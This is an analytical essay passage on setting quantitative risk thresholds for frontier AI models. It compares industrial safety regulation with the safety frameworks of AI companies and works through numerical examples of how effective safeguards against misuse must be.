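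F-N lines can also produce odd results. Suppose the only possible accident at one site kills exactly 100 people and happens slightly more often than the line allows, at 1.1 in 10,000 a year. The site fails, although it causes only 0.011 expected deaths a year. Another site, whose curve runs just below the line up to 1,000 deaths, passes with about 0.075 expected deaths a year, nearly seven times as many. HSE told its inspectors to judge sites by expected deaths, partly because research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight.

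Regulators also set very different limits. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency for an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The table applies several of these limits to the invented model.

| Limit for an event killing 1,000 people | Frequency per year | Share of the added risk that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
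| UK, transport of dangerous substances: unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 | 98.75% |
| HSE's 50-death criterion, extended with a slope of −1 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.875% |
| UK, transport of dangerous substances: acceptable below | 1 in 1 million | 99.9875% |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels: unacceptable above | 1 in 1 billion | All but 1 part in 8 million |

No developer could show that its safeguards met the Swiss limit, because it would have to show that they fail less than once in 8 million cases against people trying to defeat them.

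Copying a limit from another industry also means copying the unit it applies to. HSE's criterion applies to a single site. If all 1,400 sites were exactly at the limit of 1 in 5,000 per year, Britain would have an accident killing 50 or more people about every three and a half years. An AI company has to decide whether its limit covers one model, all its models or the whole industry, and this choice can change the required safeguards by a factor of ten or more.

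According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied their limits from others. Few have weighed costs and benefits systematically. The main exception is shipping, where regulators calculated aviation's benefit per death caused, using airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. The same method would work badly for AI because much of the value of a scientific advance never appears in a company's revenue.

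British regulators recognise a middle region of risk below the intolerable line, where a company must still reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The HSE circular valued an avoided death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that companies near the intolerable line should spend up to ten times that. If the invented developer's remaining risk is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, that is 0.1 expected deaths a year. With the tenfold multiplier, a further safeguard that halved this risk would be worth up to £825,000 a year. A rule of this kind would keep a developer improving its safeguards after it had met the limit, but AI frameworks rarely include one.

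### Two hazards above the same bar

Suppose a model creates two new dangers, each with a probability of 1 in a million a year. One is a chemical attack that would kill 2,000 people, and the other is a pandemic that would kill 10 million. Both would exceed a severity threshold of 1,000 deaths. But the expected deaths are 0.002 a year from the chemical attack and 10 a year from the pandemic, which is 5,000 times as many.

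A company with one severity threshold and one risk threshold would treat these dangers identically. On an F-N line with HSE's criterion and a slope of −1, the limit for 2,000 deaths is 1 in 200,000 a year, and the chemical attack's probability is well below that. The limit for 10 million deaths is 1 in a billion a year, and the pandemic's probability is a thousand times higher. A developer could get most of the benefit of a full curve by setting one limit for attacks that kill thousands and a much lower one for pandemics.

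### What the companies' rules require

OpenAI classes a model as High capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and as Critical if it opens an unprecedented kind of route. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them during development too, and it has promised to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

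The invented model would probably rate as High, since it makes a known kind of attack five times as likely to succeed. OpenAI would then list the ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards for each, and decide how effective each safeguard has to be. Campos and colleagues propose a similar scheme, but they derive the required effectiveness from a risk threshold, which OpenAI does not have. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which could mean stopping 90% of it or 99.9%. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, approves of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

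OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High for hacking, but has since had to consider the Critical level. Citing test results and expert assessments, it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its newest work. OpenAI says that under its legal compliance framework, it treats a model as over a threshold when it can't rule out that the model has crossed it. This is a sensible way to handle doubt about capability, but it doesn't settle how likely severe harm would be once safeguards were in place.

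OpenAI's compliance framework comes closer to using probabilities. In it, OpenAI says that it estimates the probability of every risk the document covers except manipulation, and that it won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. The framework's sections on analysing and accepting risk give neither the estimates nor the levels, so outsiders can't compare them.

Meta allows the release of a model that could "substantially contribute" to one of its catastrophic scenarios only if safeguards bring the risk down to that of a "moderate or lower" model, which it defines as one that could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios. The decision therefore depends on what counts as "substantially". Raising an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% is surely substantial. If safeguards stopped 98.75% of that increase, the chance would be 0.105%, and most people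 would not call the remaining increase substantial. If the chance were instead 0.15% or 0.2%, two careful reviewers could disagree, and Meta's definition would not settle the question.

Google DeepMind says its assessments include explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. In 2025, however, the company declined to set criteria for acceptable risk in its thresholds for models that might pursue their own aims, because it considered those thresholds still exploratory.

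Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed rules. As GovAI explains, the company's earlier promise to "keep risks below acceptable levels" implied that it would pause if it couldn't, and Anthropic removed that language in February 2026. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it has to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk, and why. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the decision.

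Anthropic's reason is that one company's caution may not make the world safer. If it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It has kept a conditional version of the old promise. If Anthropic develops a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

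GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that the old rule gave the company a reason to avoid declaring that a model had reached a threshold. But they worry that other companies will drop their commitments without adding the new reports. They also note that Anthropic still largely assesses itself, because independent review is required only in narrow circumstances.

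Weighing benefits is reasonable, and regulators do it when they decide how much risk to allow. The problem is that Anthropic makes its judgement when the model exists and customers are waiting, whereas a regulator sets the limit before anyone applies for a licence. Anthropic could keep its new approach and still publish, in advance, the probability of catastrophe that it thinks no benefit would justify.

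### Marginal risk

A rival's release can change the calculation for the hypothetical developer. Suppose a competitor has already released a model without safeguards that raises attackers' success rate to 0.4%. The developer's model now adds only 0.1 percentage points, or 0.002 attacks a year, so its safeguards have to stop 95% of the added risk instead of 98.75%. If the rival's model already raises the success rate to 0.5%, the developer adds no risk by releasing an equally capable model, even without safeguards.

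This reasoning is correct for any one company and explains why frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses, but it has a weakness when every company uses it. The competitor that went first added 0.008 attacks a year. Each company that follows adds no more, so none of them has a reason to install safeguards, leaving the world with 80 times the risk the developer had considered tolerable. Removing the competitor's model would no longer help, because attackers could use any of the others.

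Koessler and colleagues also ask which baseline to use. It might be a world without current AI systems, a world with competitors' systems, or one that also includes the company's own earlier models. They warn that if companies count the models they expect their rivals to release, each could behave recklessly partly because it predicts that the others will.

OpenAI's clause lets it relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it. The requirement to remain more protective is easy to meet when the other developer has no safeguards.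 The clause also partly undoes a good feature of OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons. Because that threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, a rival's release can't lower the model's danger rating, but the clause allows it to lower the safeguards that the rating requires.

Anthropic has expanded its clause over time. GovAI reports that the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if another company passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under the current policy, the board and the trust that oversees the company must both approve the risk report if marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with competitors'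 and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

That promise partly addresses the problem, because readers of the reports could see the total risk rising. A company could do more by keeping a fixed baseline. If the hypothetical developer always compared its models with the 0.1% success rate that attackers had before AI, its safeguards would have to stop 98.75% of the added risk, whatever its competitors did. However, it might sometimes withhold a model without protecting anyone.

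### How twelve frameworks scored

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, have checked how far company frameworks contain the parts that these calculations need. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025 and since revised, they scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its decisions, with equal weight for each of these four areas. For every criterion, one researcher gave each company a score from 0% to 100%, supported by quotations, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency. Vague promises such as "we may consider" earned lower scores than firm ones.

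| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes risk thresholds. None of the twelve companies expressed its limit as a combination of severity and probability. In the revised text, OpenAI's score on that criterion has risen from zero to 10% because it quantifies severe harm, though still without a probability. No company set a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass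 them.

The overall scores are less informative than these gaps. SaferAI took its criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, most of whom worked at SaferAI, so a low score partly means that a company manages risk differently from the way SaferAI recommends. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers scored companies' written commitments, and acknowledge that their practice could be better or worse. Several of the documents are also out of date, including Anthropic's policy, which was rewritten in 2026. But anyone can check whether a document contains a probability, and the revised study found none attached to severe harm in any of the twelve.

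According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, developers who sign the EU code of practice commit to setting clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, justifying them, and adding safety margins in case their estimates are wrong or their safeguards fail. A measurable threshold could still be a capability threshold, so the code doesn't require developers to publish a probability.

### Whether uncertain estimates can bind a decision

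Researchers outside the companies have begun to estimate the missing probabilities. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if language models could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, but fell back to 0.4% if models also had stronger safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened.

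On those figures, the safeguards and screening together remove about 92% of the added risk, leaving 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000 a year. That is ten times the hypothetical developer's limit, for an event at least 100 times as deadly as the one the limit covers. The forecast covers every AI model in the world, so no single company is responsible for all of the added risk, and part of the reduction depends on DNA suppliers and governments.

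In 2025, SaferAI published nine risk models for cyberattacks. Each one divides a type of attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. Experts, and language models simulating experts, estimated how those quantities would change as AI systems scored higher on two hacking benchmarks. A computer simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainties. The resulting models connect a test score to an amount of harm, which most company frameworks don't do.

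The strongest argument against relying on risk thresholds, according to Koessler and colleagues, is that risk estimates are too unreliable to use in deciding whether a company may sell a product. There have been few incidents, so the estimates rest mostly on models and opinion. Companies know what their systems can do, while governments know more about who might attack and how. The uncertainty also makes it easier for a company to lower its estimates to fit the limit, because it can be hard to see how much judgement went into a precise-looking number.

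Small errors in the estimates matter in the worked case. If the model raises the chance of passing each stage to 30% rather than 35%, the safeguards have to stop 96.6% of the added risk. If it raises the chance to 40%, they have to stop 99.5%. The number of attempts is even harder to know. If the advisers' figure of two a year is ten times too high, the safeguards have to stop only 87.5% of the added risk, and if it is ten times too low, they have to stop 99.875%.

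Regulators of nuclear power heard a similar objection decades ago. HSE recalls that many experts thought the risks too uncertain to quantify and the subject too difficult for the public. It published its figures anyway because it believed people ought to have an accurate account of the dangers around them. This reason answers the worry about the public better than the worry about accuracy. On accuracy, HSE warned its inspectors to treat the estimates as indications of the level of risk. It also expected every site to follow established good practice whatever the estimates showed, so an operator couldn't use a low estimate to avoid fitting a standard safety valve.

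AI developers could adopt the same rule and let an estimate add safeguards but never remove them, which would take away much of the incentive to produce low numbers. As another protection, Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate separate steps of an attack, so that none of them controls the final result. Meta already treats some uncertainty as a reason for caution. A model can reach Meta's highest risk level if it introduces new catastrophic risks whose probability or severity the company can't bound.

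A company that releases a model accepts some probability of disaster even if it refuses to estimate it. A wide range of estimates can still be enough to decide many cases. If the invented developer's safeguards stop 80% of the added risk, they fail on every estimate above, and it should not release the model. If they stop 99.9%, they pass on every estimate. The answer depends on whose estimate is right only if the safeguards stop between 87.5% and 99.875% of the added risk. In that case, the developer can gather better evidence, strengthen the safeguards, or give the riskiest features only to customers it has vetted.
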